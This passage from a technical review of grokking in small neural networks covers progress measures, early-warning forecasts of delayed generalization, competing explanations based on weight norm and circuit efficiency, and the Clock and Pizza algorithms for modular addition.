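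In ordinary networks, Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any single weight since the start of training, a measure suggested by their theory. It rose steadily during the plateau and looked different when they trained a network on pure noise. Nanda and colleagues instead took their measures from a circuit they had already found.

### Restricted loss and excluded loss

Both measures take the logit ablations used on the finished network and apply them at earlier points in training. Nanda and colleagues compute restricted loss by keeping only the constant term and the 20 products of waves at the five key frequencies. If restricted loss falls, this small part of the output is getting better at addition, regardless of changes in the rest of the network.

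To compute excluded loss, Nanda and colleagues delete the waves at the key frequencies, keep everything else, and measure the loss on the training examples only. Test examples would be of little use, since a network that has only memorized gets them wrong even without the deletion. A network can get training examples right either from memory or by using the circuit, and the deletion separates the two. Because a memorized table is a list of unrelated facts, they expected it to occupy all the frequencies, so deleting five would hardly affect it. The same deletion should remove almost everything that a network relying on the circuit uses. Excluded loss is therefore low while the network relies on memory and high once it relies on the circuit.

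They also tracked two cruder quantities that do not require a list of key frequencies. The first, the Gini coefficient, measures how unequally a weight matrix is divided among the frequencies. It is 0 when all 56 have equal shares and about 0.91 when five have equal shares and the others have nothing. The second is the sum of the squared weights. If this falls while training loss stays low, the network is fitting the same examples with smaller weights.

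### Memorization, circuit formation and cleanup

In the main run, these curves divide training into three phases.

| | Memorization (epochs 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test loss | High | High and flat | Falls suddenly |
| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |
| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
| Gini coefficient | Nearly flat | Rises slowly | Rises sharply |

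During memorization, training loss and excluded loss fell together, which means the network was fitting the training examples without the frequencies it would later depend on.

Training and test loss stayed flat for the next 8,000 epochs. During this period, excluded loss rose while the sum of squared weights fell smoothly. The rise in excluded loss means that the network's answers on the training examples increasingly depended on the key frequencies. The network was replacing memorized answers with computed ones, which did not change training loss because both methods give the right answer on those examples.

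In cleanup, the sum of squared weights dropped sharply as weight decay removed what was left of the memorized solution. Test accuracy jumped only in this phase, after the circuit had formed. On an unseen pair, the logits combine the circuit's contribution with an arbitrary contribution from the memorizing weights. Suppose the circuit puts the right answer 3 points ahead of every other answer, but the memorizing weights add 5 points to one of the wrong ones. The network then answers wrongly even though the circuit works. Once weight decay shrinks those 5 points below 3, the network answers correctly without any change in the circuit.

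Nanda and colleagues checked this by measuring accuracy with only the key frequencies kept. The stripped-down network generalized earlier than the full one did.

The phases overlap. Restricted loss kept falling during cleanup, so the circuit was still improving while the memorized part disappeared, and both changes probably contributed to the jump. The four networks trained from other random seeds went through the same phases and also finished memorizing by about epoch 1,400, but the timing of circuit formation and cleanup varied between runs.

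A run without weight decay did not grok. Its excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the circuit never formed. Excluded loss thus distinguished a network that would later generalize from one that would not, while both had memorized their training examples and failed on new ones.

### Explaining a jump after it has happened

Computing restricted or excluded loss requires the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues read off the trained network's output weights. These frequencies differ from seed to seed, so nobody could have calculated either measure at epoch 5,000 of a new run. In a footnote, Nanda and colleagues suggest computing excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the largest value, which gave broadly similar curves. This version works during training, but only for someone who already knows that the network will use waves to add.

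Even if restricted loss could be tracked during training, it would not show when test accuracy will rise. It declines over thousands of epochs, and no known value marks the point at which the rise must occur. Nanda and colleagues say that they "lack a general notion of criticality" that would let them predict the timing. They also note that their measures took much manual work and apply only to small networks on one task.

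### Measures that need no finished network

*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues, 2024) introduces two progress measures for modular arithmetic in general. Fourier frequency density is the share of sine and cosine components in a weight matrix that are more than half as large as the largest component of the same type. It is low when a few frequencies dominate, as in addition. The Fourier coefficient ratio divides the smaller of the sine and cosine components at each frequency by the larger, then averages the results. It is low when the matrix consists mostly of sines or mostly of cosines, as in multiplication.

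These two measures can be computed during training without knowing the key frequencies. In one-layer transformers with p = 97, Furuta and colleagues found that one or both fell as test accuracy rose. This describes the transition as it happens, but they did not use it to predict when the transition would occur. The choice of measure also depends on the operation. Density is not very useful for multiplication because the network spreads its weight over all frequencies, a pattern that *The Discrete-Log Clock* traced to how the numbers are labelled.

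Training loss can be measured in any run, whatever the task. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on modular addition with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and measured how strongly the training loss oscillated in the first 400 steps. Across these combinations, the pattern of strong early oscillation resembled the pattern of generalization by step 10,000. The resemblance suggests whether a network will generalize, but not when, and it wasn't tested on new runs.

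Training instability and grokking don't always occur together. Notsawo and colleagues found that large learning rates can increase oscillation without producing generalization. Nanda and colleagues report that many of their one-layer networks grokked without slingshots, a related instability in which training repeatedly breaks down and recovers.

The local learning coefficient is more general still. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different settings of the weights do the same job. Zhang, Shen and colleagues, in *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, give the central approximation as

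F ≈ nL + λ ln n,

where n is the number of training examples, L is the loss per example and λ is the coefficient. The theory favours solutions with a low F. If two solutions fit the data equally well, it favours the one with the lower λ, which roughly means the one whose weights have more room to vary without harming performance. A fall in λ might therefore reveal a general solution taking over from a memorized one before test accuracy does.

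*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) examines how far the theory can explain when a model will grok. It describes the coefficient as extremely non-trivial to measure, and estimates it by random sampling near the current weights. According to Howe's *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), earlier work with the coefficient identified stages of training only in retrospect.

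### Alarms tested on new runs

Howe argues that researchers had proposed many early-warning signals without scoring them as forecasts. A fair test needs runs that were not used to set the signal's alarm threshold, including some in which the network never generalizes. If the network generalized in every test run, a useless alarm that went off at the start of each run would look excellent, because it would catch every jump and give the longest possible warning.

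Several papers from 2026 at least partly meet this standard. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, predict the length of the delay with a formula. They treat generalization as arriving when V, the sum of squared weights, has shrunk to a threshold V*, and they take V to shrink exponentially under weight decay. This gives

delay ≈ ln(V_mem / V*) / (2κηd),

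where V_mem is the value of V when memorization is complete, η is the learning rate and d is the strength of weight decay. The correction κ depends on the type of network and is about 0.24 for a one-layer transformer. With η = 0.001 and d = 1, for example, a network whose V has to shrink to a tenth would take about 4,800 steps. Truong and colleagues fixed κ and V* using one group of runs, then applied the formula to runs with other settings.

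*ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) uses held-out examples to measure how well the layer just before the output groups questions by answer. Questions with the same answer should end up close together, and questions with different answers far apart. The method flags a run when the ratio of the distance between answer groups to the spread within them reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000.

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, updates the network on two small batches of training examples, one after the other, and repeats this in the opposite order. The distance between the two resulting sets of weights indicates how sharply the loss curves around the current weights. Xu's alarm requires this distance, corrected for the size of the updates, to exceed both ten times its early value and a fixed minimum.

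*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (Wang, Ying and Kanamori, 2026) tracks the probabilities that the network gives to the right answers on 100 training examples. It fits a linear model to how these probabilities change over a short stretch of training, and raises an alarm when the fit is unusually poor twice in a row.

| Source | Runs not used to set the rule | Result on those runs |
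|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues | 26 runs with other settings | Predicted delay wrong by 17.7% on average |
| Golwala | 8 runs, all of which grokked | Alarm 500–1,300 steps early in all 8 |
| Xu | 27 runs that grokked, on two new tasks | Early alarm in at least 25 |
| Wang and colleagues | 17 runs, 5 of which grokked | Early alarm in 4 of the 5, false alarm in 6 of the other 12 |
| Howe | New runs on handwritten digits | Alarm typically 10,400 steps early, with no false alarms on runs that had learned the wrong structure |

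Truong and colleagues' formula comes closest to predicting when a network will grok. Its average error is about as small as it could be, since runs with identical settings differ by around 20%. The error rose to 23.3% over all 46 runs, which included other architectures and tasks. But the formula assumes that the network will grok and predicts only the length of the delay, so it cannot be used to predict whether grokking will happen.

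All eight of Golwala's runs grokked, so they provide no evidence about false alarms. The measure also uses the correct answers to held-out questions, so it is closer to a more sensitive test score than to a sign visible in training alone. Golwala found that a large drop in the size of the weights came, on average, about 450 steps after the jump. This is compatible with Truong and colleagues' formula, which predicts in advance how long the drop will take.

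The alarm rule Xu set on modular arithmetic transferred well to translating commands such as "jump twice" into actions and to tracking the depth of nested brackets. But the time of the alarm is a poor guide to the time of the jump. In two bracket runs with the same learning rate, an alarm at step 1,000 came 43,000 steps before the jump, and an alarm at step 13,500 came 15,500 steps before it. Xu fits a close mathematical relation between the length of the warning and the time of the jump, but this doesn't help someone who does not yet know when the jump will happen. False alarms are also a concern, because in modular arithmetic the measure grew 30 to 50 times in networks that never grokked. That is more than the tenfold rise the alarm requires, though the fixed minimum might still have prevented an alarm.

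Wang and colleagues tested their signal on enough failed runs to expose false alarms, and six of its ten alarms were false. On another group of seeds, the same rule missed every run that grokked. They present the signal as a way to pick out stretches of training for closer inspection, not as a general predictor.

Howe assembled 466 grokking runs, some on modular arithmetic and some on images of handwritten digits. Forecasts of generalization on the digits held up in further runs, judged by criteria Howe had registered in advance. On modular arithmetic, no forecasting method could keep false alarms to 5%, and some networks that had learned the relevant structure but could not generalize showed stronger signs of progress than networks that were about to generalize. Thresholds fitted to one kind of task did not work on the other.

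One of Howe's measures appeared to give 34,200 steps of warning but failed on new runs. It had mostly been detecting changes Howe made to the training procedure. Howe had more success forecasting when small language models learn to continue repeated text, a skill for which researchers already knew of a circuit that forms first.

### Are sudden abilities artefacts of the metric?

The way tests are scored explains why some abilities seem to appear abruptly as language models get larger. Howe cites "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) on this point. Suppose a test counts a five-digit answer as right only if every digit is right. If the chance of getting each digit right rises evenly from 50% to 70% to 90%, the score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. Scoring each digit separately would show steady improvement.

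Grokking is not an artefact of using an all-or-nothing metric such as accuracy. Loss reflects partial improvement, yet in the main run of Nanda and colleagues test loss also stayed flat for thousands of epochs and then fell suddenly. The plateaus on sparse parity also appear in both the loss and the error rate.

Barak and colleagues also compared different network designs on the same task with the same metric. Two of the designs, wide networks whose neurons compute a power of their input, had no plateau. Their error fell at a roughly constant rate from the beginning, so the plateau must depend on the network.

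A finer metric can even reveal more jumps. In the five-digit addition experiment with unlimited data, Nanda and colleagues also computed the loss for each digit separately and found a sudden drop that was invisible in the average because it overlapped with another.

Restricted loss scores the answers that the network would have given with most of its output deleted. It therefore differs from the smoother metrics favoured by people who regard sudden abilities as artefacts, which rescore the network's actual answers. Before cleanup, the actual network still failed on unseen sums, and no scoring rule would have made it useful for them. Grokking thus shows that behaviour can change abruptly while the computation responsible for it develops gradually. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* draws the practical lesson that a surprising jump during training is a reason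 to look for better internal measures of progress.

The metric does affect the date of a jump. At the highest learning rate in Xu's bracket task, test accuracy crossed the 98% threshold at least 80 times in each run. One network first reached it at step 900 but did not stay above it for three checks in a row until step 11,900, so the two definitions give grokking dates that differ by a factor of 13. The change also looks more or less sudden depending on the scale. Cleanup in the main run of Nanda and colleagues took 4,600 epochs, more than three times as long as memorization.

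## Why generalization comes so late

Hidden progress explains how test accuracy can jump while the circuit behind it develops gradually, but not why a network memorizes first, or why training then replaces a memorized solution that is already correct on every training example. Researchers have proposed at least half a dozen explanations, most based on the size of the network's weights.

### Circuit efficiency

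*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes training as a competition between a circuit that memorizes and a circuit that generalizes. Once both fit the training set, larger logits still lower the loss, which pushes each circuit's weights up, while weight decay pushes them down. A circuit is more efficient if it produces larger logits for the same total size of weights. Growing a more efficient circuit lowers the loss more, and weight decay penalizes it less for the same logits, so it supplies more of the network's output when the two forces balance.

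On this account, grokking requires a generalizing circuit that exists alongside the memorizing one, is more efficient, and takes longer to learn. The memorizing circuit therefore dominates early. Later, training can reduce the total penalty by shifting weight to the generalizing circuit, even though training accuracy is already perfect.

Varma and colleagues used a simulation with no real network to check that these ingredients are enough. Two fixed lookup tables stand in for the circuits. The general table is right on every input, while the memorizing table is right on the training set and gives high probability to wrong answers elsewhere. Training adjusts only how strongly each table counts. Each strength is the product of two numbers, and each number grows at a rate that depends on the other, so a strength that starts small grows slowly at first. When the general table needed half as much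 weight but started with a value 200 times smaller, test loss fell late. When the general table needed more weight than the memorizing table, its strength never grew. When both tables started with equal strength, test loss fell together with training loss.

Real networks might lack these ingredients, so Varma and colleagues also give a reason why generalizing should be more efficient. A memorizing circuit has to change for almost every new training example, while a generalizing circuit already gets the new example right. Suppose that memorizing needs one unit of weight per sum and that the addition circuit needs 1,000 units for any number of sums. Memorizing then needs less weight below 1,000 sums, and the addition circuit needs less above. They call this threshold the critical dataset size.

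Doubling the strength of weight decay doubles the weight penalty for both circuits, so it doesn't change which one has the lower penalty. The strength should therefore affect how long a network takes to generalize, but not how much data it needs to generalize eventually.

"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" measured how large the weights had to be to reach a given logit in one-layer transformers trained on addition mod 113. The memorizing networks were trained on random labels, which have no rule to find. The generalizing networks were trained on large parts of the addition table, and over 95% of the size of their logits came from the waves that the Clock algorithm produces. As the training set grew, the memorizing networks needed larger weights to reach the same logit, and the generalizing networks did not. The results varied a lot between seeds, however, and some memorizing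 networks needed smaller weights than some generalizing ones.

### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

From the idea of a critical dataset size, Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that has already grokked should stop generalizing if it continues training on only a small part of its examples. With so few examples, memorizing becomes the more efficient solution again. They called this ungrokking and observed it in networks trained first on the full table and then on a small subset. Training accuracy stayed at 100%, but accuracy on the remaining sums fell to nearly zero.

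The drop was sharp when they plotted final accuracy against the size of the subset, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided. They also saw ungrokking on many other arithmetic and permutation tasks. Neural networks often forget old skills when they train on new material, but these networks received none. Ungrokking is the best evidence for the efficiency account, because a theory that only describes how networks improve gives no reason to expect it.

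Near the critical size, the theory allowed either one circuit to take over or both to share the output. If they shared it, test accuracy would rise late and stop partway, an outcome called semi-grokking. To look for it, Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on training sets of 1,500 to 2,050 sums. At least six clearly ended that way, including one with a test accuracy of 83%. Many others paused at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing fully. One network with 1,532 training sums reached about 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million, and then rose to 100% as its weights suddenly shrank. Varma and colleagues suspect that training had found a more efficient version of the generalizing circuit. Semi-grokking is weaker evidence for the theory than ungrokking, because the theory did not require it to occur.

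The two experiments also imply different critical sizes. A semi-grokking network reached a test accuracy of about 70% with around 2,000 training sums, while ungrokked networks settled at 70% with only 800 to 1,000. If relative efficiency alone decided the outcome, the initial weights would not matter. Varma and colleagues concede that the critical size is "an oversimplified concept", because the initial weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds. They also found that, on small training sets, networks started from grokked weights ended with a lower training loss than networks started from random weights, so a network can remain in a solution that is worse even on the loss it is trained to minimize.

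A result from Nanda and colleagues also appears to conflict with the claim about weight decay. Their networks for p = 53, trained on about 840 sums, generalized only with five times the usual weight decay. The networks with less weight decay may just have needed more training time, which would be consistent with the efficiency account.

### Weight norm and initialization

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) studied the weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) rather than circuits. They trained networks with the norm held fixed at different values and recorded the losses. Plotted against the norm, training loss is L-shaped, high at very small norms and near zero at all larger ones. Test loss is U-shaped, with its lowest point at a norm they call w_c.

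A network that starts with a norm well above w_c quickly finds a nearby solution that fits the training set. The gradient there is almost zero, so only weight decay still moves the weights. It shrinks them exponentially, and the time to reach w_c is

t ≈ ln(w₀ / w_c) / γ,

where w₀ is the starting norm and γ is the rate of decay. Halving the decay doubles the delay. A network that starts at or below w_c should generalize quickly, provided its weights are not so small that it cannot train. In a test where one small network learned to imitate another, the time to fit the training set did not depend on weight decay, and the time to generalize was inversely proportional to it.

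Liu and colleagues then used the theory to produce grokking where it does not normally occur. For images of handwritten digits, they cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and enlarged the initial weights, and test accuracy rose long after training accuracy. For film reviews, they made the initial weights six times larger than usual. The network fitted its training set within about 100 steps and began to generalize around step 1,000, though without a sharp jump. When they tripled the initial weights of a network predicting a property of molecules, test loss dropped suddenly around step 10,000. They also almost eliminated grokking on algorithmic data by keeping the weight norm small.

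Being able to create and remove the delay is strong evidence that the weight norm matters. But networks grok modular addition from ordinary initial weights, which the simple version of the theory does not explain. Liu and colleagues point out that the norm rises far above its initial value while the network memorizes, and falls below it when the network generalizes. They attribute the difference between tasks to how much each depends on a good internal representation, which raises accuracy from 95% to 100% on digits but from chance to 100% on modular addition.

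Other results suggest that the norm is not the whole explanation. Power and colleagues tried a form of weight decay that pulls weights towards their random initial values instead of towards zero. It also helped networks generalize from less data, though slightly less than decay towards zero did, and they concluded that a preference for small weights explains only part of the benefit. Miller, O'Neill and Bui find the mechanism plausible in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023), but they consider it too strict to assume that good solutions lie around one particular norm.

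*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* derives upper and lower bounds on the delay from the same idea. The bounds have nearly the same form as the forecasting formula of Truong and colleagues. Up to a constant factor, the delay is ln(V_mem / V_post) divided by the rate at which the optimizer shrinks the squared weights, where V_mem is again the sum of squared weights at memorization and V_post is the sum after grokking. In 49 runs with seven primes from 53 to 127, predicted and measured delays had a correlation of 0.91. The average delay fell from 2,086 steps at the smallest prime to 585 at the largest, while V_mem / V_post fell from about 29 to 7.5.

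The law does less well in other comparisons. Among ten runs with identical settings, it predicted a delay of 1,291 steps for the run with the longest delay, 1,400 steps, but 1,368 for a run with a delay of only 800. The law captures the effect of the settings but not the differences between seeds. As the learning rate fell to a twentieth of its highest value, grokking time grew more than inverse proportionality would predict, and the product of the two rose from 1.68 to 10.04 instead of staying constant.

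The same paper proves that, for training with weight decay, a delay can occur only if the weights are larger at memorization than after generalization. The 15 sparse parity runs agree with this. They had no delay, and their squared weights ended 1.6 to 2 times larger than when the network fitted the training set. But this is a weak test of the theorem because these networks had already generalized when they fitted the training set, so the norm recorded at "memorization" may not belong to a memorized solution.

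### From fixed features to learned ones

Kumar and colleagues (2023) explain the delay by a change in how the network learns. Write θ₀ for the initial weights and θ for the current ones. While θ stays close to θ₀, the output f for an input x is approximately

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

In lazy training, the gradient ∇f at the random initial weights acts as a fixed set of features, and training only adjusts how much each one counts. In rich training, or feature learning, the weights change enough to change the features. A network that groks starts by fitting its training set lazily, with random features that are little use for unseen sums. It generalizes later, when it learns features that suit the task, such as the circles in the Clock algorithm.

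According to Miller and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues observed a form of grokking without any explicit penalty on complexity, so their explanation, unlike some others, does not require weight decay. Miller and colleagues also cite Lyu and colleagues (2023), who proved that a sharp transition from lazy to rich training can cause grokking under idealized conditions with a little weight decay. The *Omnigrok* experiments also fit this account, because large initial weights tend to keep a network in the lazy regime for longer. The account does not explain why the new features should be the right ones.

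It also conflicts with the derivation of the norm-separation law, which assumes that the network stays approximately linear in its weights while they shrink. This is the condition for lazy training, which, according to Kumar and colleagues, must end before the network can generalize. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* acknowledges that its formal guarantee requires a width far above 2,000, while the networks it tested had a width of 128. It defends the assumption by showing that the squared weights shrank almost perfectly exponentially. But weight decay can produce an exponential decline whether or not the features change, so the law may predict the timing roughly correctly for reasons other than those in its proof.

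### Grokking without a neural network

Miller and colleagues found delayed generalization in models that have no layers or circuits. One was linear regression, which predicts from a weighted sum of its inputs. They trained it on two points, each with one useful input, x, and three distractions: x², x³ and sin(100x). The weights started at 0.0005 on x and 0.9 on each distraction. Accuracy on unseen points was well below training accuracy from about epoch 20 to epoch 1,000, then caught up. The model did not grok without a penalty on large weights.

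Miller and colleagues also found grokking in Gaussian processes, which predict from the similarity between a new example and known ones. Training tunes how quickly similarity declines with distance. Here too, grokking disappeared when the researchers removed the term that penalizes complexity.

Linear regression can also generalize late, but it cannot move from lazy to rich training, because its output is always exactly linear in its weights. That transition therefore cannot explain every case of delayed generalization. Both linear regression and transformers fit the training data quickly, then move slowly towards a simpler solution. The linear example is contrived, though, with two training points and deliberately misleading initial weights, and its final accuracy on unseen points did not always reach 100%. It shows that delayed generalization doesn't require a complex model, but it does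 little to explain the abrupt jump on modular addition.

### Can networks grok without weight decay?

Power and colleagues' network generalized on division without weight decay in a million-step run, whereas the one-layer networks of Nanda and colleagues did not grok without some regularization. These results conflict less than they seem to, mainly because the division run was so long. It showed very little generalization before step 100,000, and Nanda and colleagues ended their main experiment at step 40,000. If Power and colleagues had stopped there too, they would have reported that their network memorized without generalizing.

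The setups also differed in ways that favour generalization in the division run. That run trained on half of the table instead of 30%, and used two layers instead of one. Power and colleagues normally trained on small random batches, which add noise to each step, and found that this noise helps generalization, whereas Nanda and colleagues used the whole training set at every step.

Even so, something other than weight decay must have moved the division network towards a general solution. One candidate is the slingshot, a cycle of breakdown and recovery described by Thilak and colleagues (2022). According to Varma and colleagues, *The Slingshot Mechanism* suggests that slingshots cause grokking, particularly without weight decay. Optimizers such as Adam scale each step by the recent size of the gradients. After a network has fitted its training set, the gradients become tiny, and a modest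 increase can then cause a very large step. Nanda and colleagues suspect that slingshots act as a hidden form of regularization. They saw strong slingshots in their own two-layer networks, so this is a plausible explanation for the division run. It cannot be the general cause of grokking, because most of the networks that Varma and colleagues trained had no slingshots.

Prieto and colleagues (2025) studied the role of rounding errors, as Yildirim (2026) describes in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*. After a network has fitted its training set, further training lowers the loss by enlarging the logits, but computers store numbers with limited precision. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding a positive number below about 6 × 10⁻⁸ to 1 gives exactly 1. When the right answer's logit is about 17 higher than all the others, its computed probability rounds to 1 and the loss to 0, and that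 example stops contributing to the gradient. Prieto and colleagues call this Softmax Collapse. If it happens on most examples, learning can stall before the network generalizes.

On this account, weight decay keeps the logits small enough for training to continue, and need not be what selects the general solution. Slingshots may also be connected to rounding, since Nanda and colleagues could produce them in a one-layer network by calculating the loss less precisely. But they had to lower the precision to do this, which suggests that rounding was not the main obstacle in their usual setup.

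Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, trained a two-layer MLP on modular addition without weight decay, and it reached perfect test accuracy. This confirms that a network can generalize without weight decay. The experiment is less informative about the delay, because they trained on 80% of the addition table, and Nanda and colleagues' transformers generalized immediately with that much data.

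The type of regularization also matters. In experiments by Nanda and colleagues, models still grokked when dropout replaced weight decay, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights did not lead to grokking at any of the three strengths they tried. They suspect that this penalty confines the computation to a few neurons, while the Fourier addition circuit has to be spread over many.

Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete, because grokking can happen without weight decay. They suggest that gradient descent also has a weaker bias towards efficient circuits, which adds to the effect of weight decay. This would explain why less weight decay means a longer delay and why removing it does not always prevent grokking. When a small transformer is trained for only tens of thousands of steps, though, whether it generalizes before training ends often depends on weight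 decay.

### Architectures that shorten or remove the delay

Explanations can also be tested by changing the network before training. Yildirim prevented the transformer from encoding information in the length of its internal vectors. The modified network rescales the vector at each position to length 1 before and after every layer. It also rescales the output weights for each answer to length 1, so each logit is 10 times the cosine of an angle and stays between −10 and 10.

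At the higher of two learning rates, ordinary networks took an average of 7,800 epochs to generalize on addition mod 113, while the modified networks took 820 without weight decay. At the lower rate, the averages were 54,160 and 2,480. Training and test accuracy rose together in the modified networks, with no separate period of memorization. Replacing learned attention with equal weights on all three tokens also removed the delay in ordinary networks.

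The same constraint was harmful when the task was to combine rearrangements of five objects, where order matters. Of 20 ordinary networks, 16 grokked within 100,000 epochs, while none of the 20 modified networks did. Yildirim concludes that the constraint helps only when it matches the structure of the task, as length-1 vectors match the circles used for modular addition. The modified networks still fitted their training sets perfectly, so fixing the length of the vectors does not stop a network from memorizing.

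Yildirim's design changes several things at once. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (Hampton, Khan and Khan, 2026) separated them in a study of 960 runs. Its central experiment tested every combination of four changes: rescaling the internal vectors, rescaling the output weights, multiplying the logits by 10, and adding weight decay. Each combination had ten seeds, for a total of 160 runs. The table shows how many networks exceeded 95% test accuracy within 50,000 epochs and the average epoch at which they did.

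| Output layer | No weight decay, ordinary vectors | Weight decay, ordinary vectors | No weight decay, length-1 vectors | Weight decay, length-1 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 2 (44,100) | 0 | 10 (4,500) |
| Logits × 10 | 0 | 10 (21,900) | 0 | 10 (2,760) |
| Rescaled weights | 0 | 10 (24,680) | 9 (911) | 10 (660) |
| Rescaled weights, logits × 10 | 0 | 10 (9,420) | 10 (1,240) | 10 (820) |

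Length-1 vectors are thus neither sufficient nor necessary for grokking, although every fast combination includes them. Without weight decay, networks succeeded only when both the internal vectors and the output weights had a fixed length, which is also the only case in which the logits were bounded. In that case 19 of 20 runs succeeded, while all 60 runs with unbounded logits failed.

The account of Prieto and colleagues predicts this pattern. When both lengths are fixed and the logits are not multiplied by 10, the logits must stay between −1 and 1. With 113 possible answers, the right one can never get a probability above about 6%, so the loss never gets close to zero and training always has something left to improve. But Hampton and colleagues caution that rescaling the vectors changes both the geometry inside the network and the size of its outputs, and their experiment cannot show which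 change matters.

They also gave ordinary networks a head start by filling some of the embedding's dimensions with sines and cosines at the five key frequencies from Nanda and colleagues. Without weight decay, none of the ten networks generalized. With weight decay, eight of ten did, compared with two of ten without the head start. Those eight took 28,550 epochs on average. Learning the circles is therefore not the only slow step, since the network still has to combine them correctly and shed what it has memorized.

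The speed-up was also less reliable than the averages suggest. The complete design, with the head start and without weight decay, worked in only one of ten runs on subtraction. It failed in all ten runs on addition mod 59, where Hampton and colleagues had kept the frequencies chosen for 113. It also failed in every run with 10, 11, 12 or 16 layers, whereas ordinary networks could still generalize. With two layers, it reached 95% much sooner than the ordinary design, but only 20 of its 25 networks were still above 95% at the end, compared with 23 of 25 ordinary networks.

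### Which explanations compete

Circuit efficiency, *Omnigrok* and the norm-separation law largely describe the same process. Circuit efficiency compares the weight norm that two solutions need, *Omnigrok* tracks the total norm as training moves from one to the other, and the norm-separation law estimates how long this takes. Varma and colleagues make part of this connection, arguing that large initial weights delay the general solution on tasks such as recognizing digits.

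Hwang and Park measure how far a network's answers violate symmetries such as a + b = b + a. They find that networks reach perfect test accuracy once the violations fall below a certain level, and they think networks generalize because they learn these symmetries. But a network that answers every sum correctly satisfies the symmetries automatically, so the violations could instead fall because the network is generalizing.

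The main disagreement is over whether networks generalize because their weights shrink. In the weight-based accounts they do, at least under weight decay. In the lazy-to-rich account, networks generalize because their features change, and smaller weights may only accompany this. Long runs without weight decay, with the logits calculated precisely enough to avoid Softmax Collapse, could help distinguish these accounts. If test accuracy still jumped late while the weights kept growing, shrinking weights could not be the general cause.

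Softmax Collapse explains why some networks stop learning, but not why those that continue end up with the general solution, so it doesn't really conflict with either view. The slingshot explanation conflicts with the others only if slingshots are supposed to cause all grokking. If they are one source of regularization among several, they fit into the efficiency account.

None of these explanations settles why the general circuit takes longer to learn. One possibility, suggested by Barak and colleagues' work on sparse parity, is that when the parts of a solution are useful only in combination, each part gets a weak training signal until the others have formed. The Fourier addition circuit fits this description, because accurate waves in the embedding are of little use until the neurons and the output layer can combine them. Varma and colleagues built the same kind of slow start into their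 simulation by hand, and they list its cause in real networks as an open question.

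## Whether different networks learn the same algorithm

Nanda needed several weeks to work out how one network adds, and the result is more useful if it also describes other networks. Universality is the hypothesis that different networks trained on the same task learn the same algorithm. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes a strong version, in which the same circuits appear in every network trained in a similar way, from a weak version, in which all the networks draw on one family of circuits but may use different members of it. Later researchers proposed a looser version, in which networks need only share an abstract strategy and can carry it out differently.

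Modular addition counts against strong universality, because networks that differ only in their random seed use different key frequencies. Small changes in network design produce larger differences.

### The Pizza algorithm

Zhong and colleagues found the Pizza algorithm in a transformer with constant attention. It represents the two inputs as points on a circle and averages those points instead of adding their angles, so the result usually lies inside the circle.

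On a 12-hour clock face, 1 is at 30° and 3 is at 90°, so their midpoint lies in the direction of 60°, or 2 o'clock, which is half their sum. The midpoint of 12 and 4 lies in the same direction but closer to the centre. The midpoint of 7 and 9, which also add up to 4 on the clock, lies in the opposite direction, towards 8 o'clock. Every pair that adds up to 4 has its midpoint on the line through 2 and 8 o'clock, and every pair that adds up to 5 has its midpoint on the line through 2:30 and 8:30. The 12 possible answers divide the disc into 24 slices, two for each answer, which is why this method is called the Pizza algorithm.

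To get from the midpoint to the answer, the network has to double the midpoint's angle. Doubling 60° gives 120°, the position of 4, and doubling 240° gives 480°, which is the same position. A network can approximate this doubling with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and turning the axes by 45° gives a similar formula for sin 2t. ReLU neurons can easily compute absolute values, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but the multiplication that the Clock algorithm needs is harder for them.

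The score of a candidate answer c at one frequency is then approximately

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is 1 when the inputs are equal and 0.87 when they are 1 and 3. The second factor is the Clock algorithm's score.

The method fails when the two inputs are opposite each other, because every candidate then scores zero. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although their sums are 8 and 10. With an odd p, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. For p = 59, which Zhong and colleagues used, the first factor can drop to 0.027, so the right answer scores barely higher than the others.

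Using several circles solves most of this problem, because numbers that are nearly opposite at one frequency are usually not opposite at another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the embedding, the network answered 32.8% of sums correctly. It got 91.4% right with three circles and all of them right with six.

The other three circles had twice the frequencies of the first three, which lets them correct specifically for inputs at opposite points. Doubling the frequency puts 1 and 7 at the same place, 60°. The opposite direction is 240°, the position of the correct answer, 8, so the network only has to reverse the sign of the midpoint on the doubled circle. This correction points the wrong way for inputs that are close together, but the main circle gives a strong score in those cases. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the extra circles form early in training to cover the gaps,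 and that weight decay later reduces their role.

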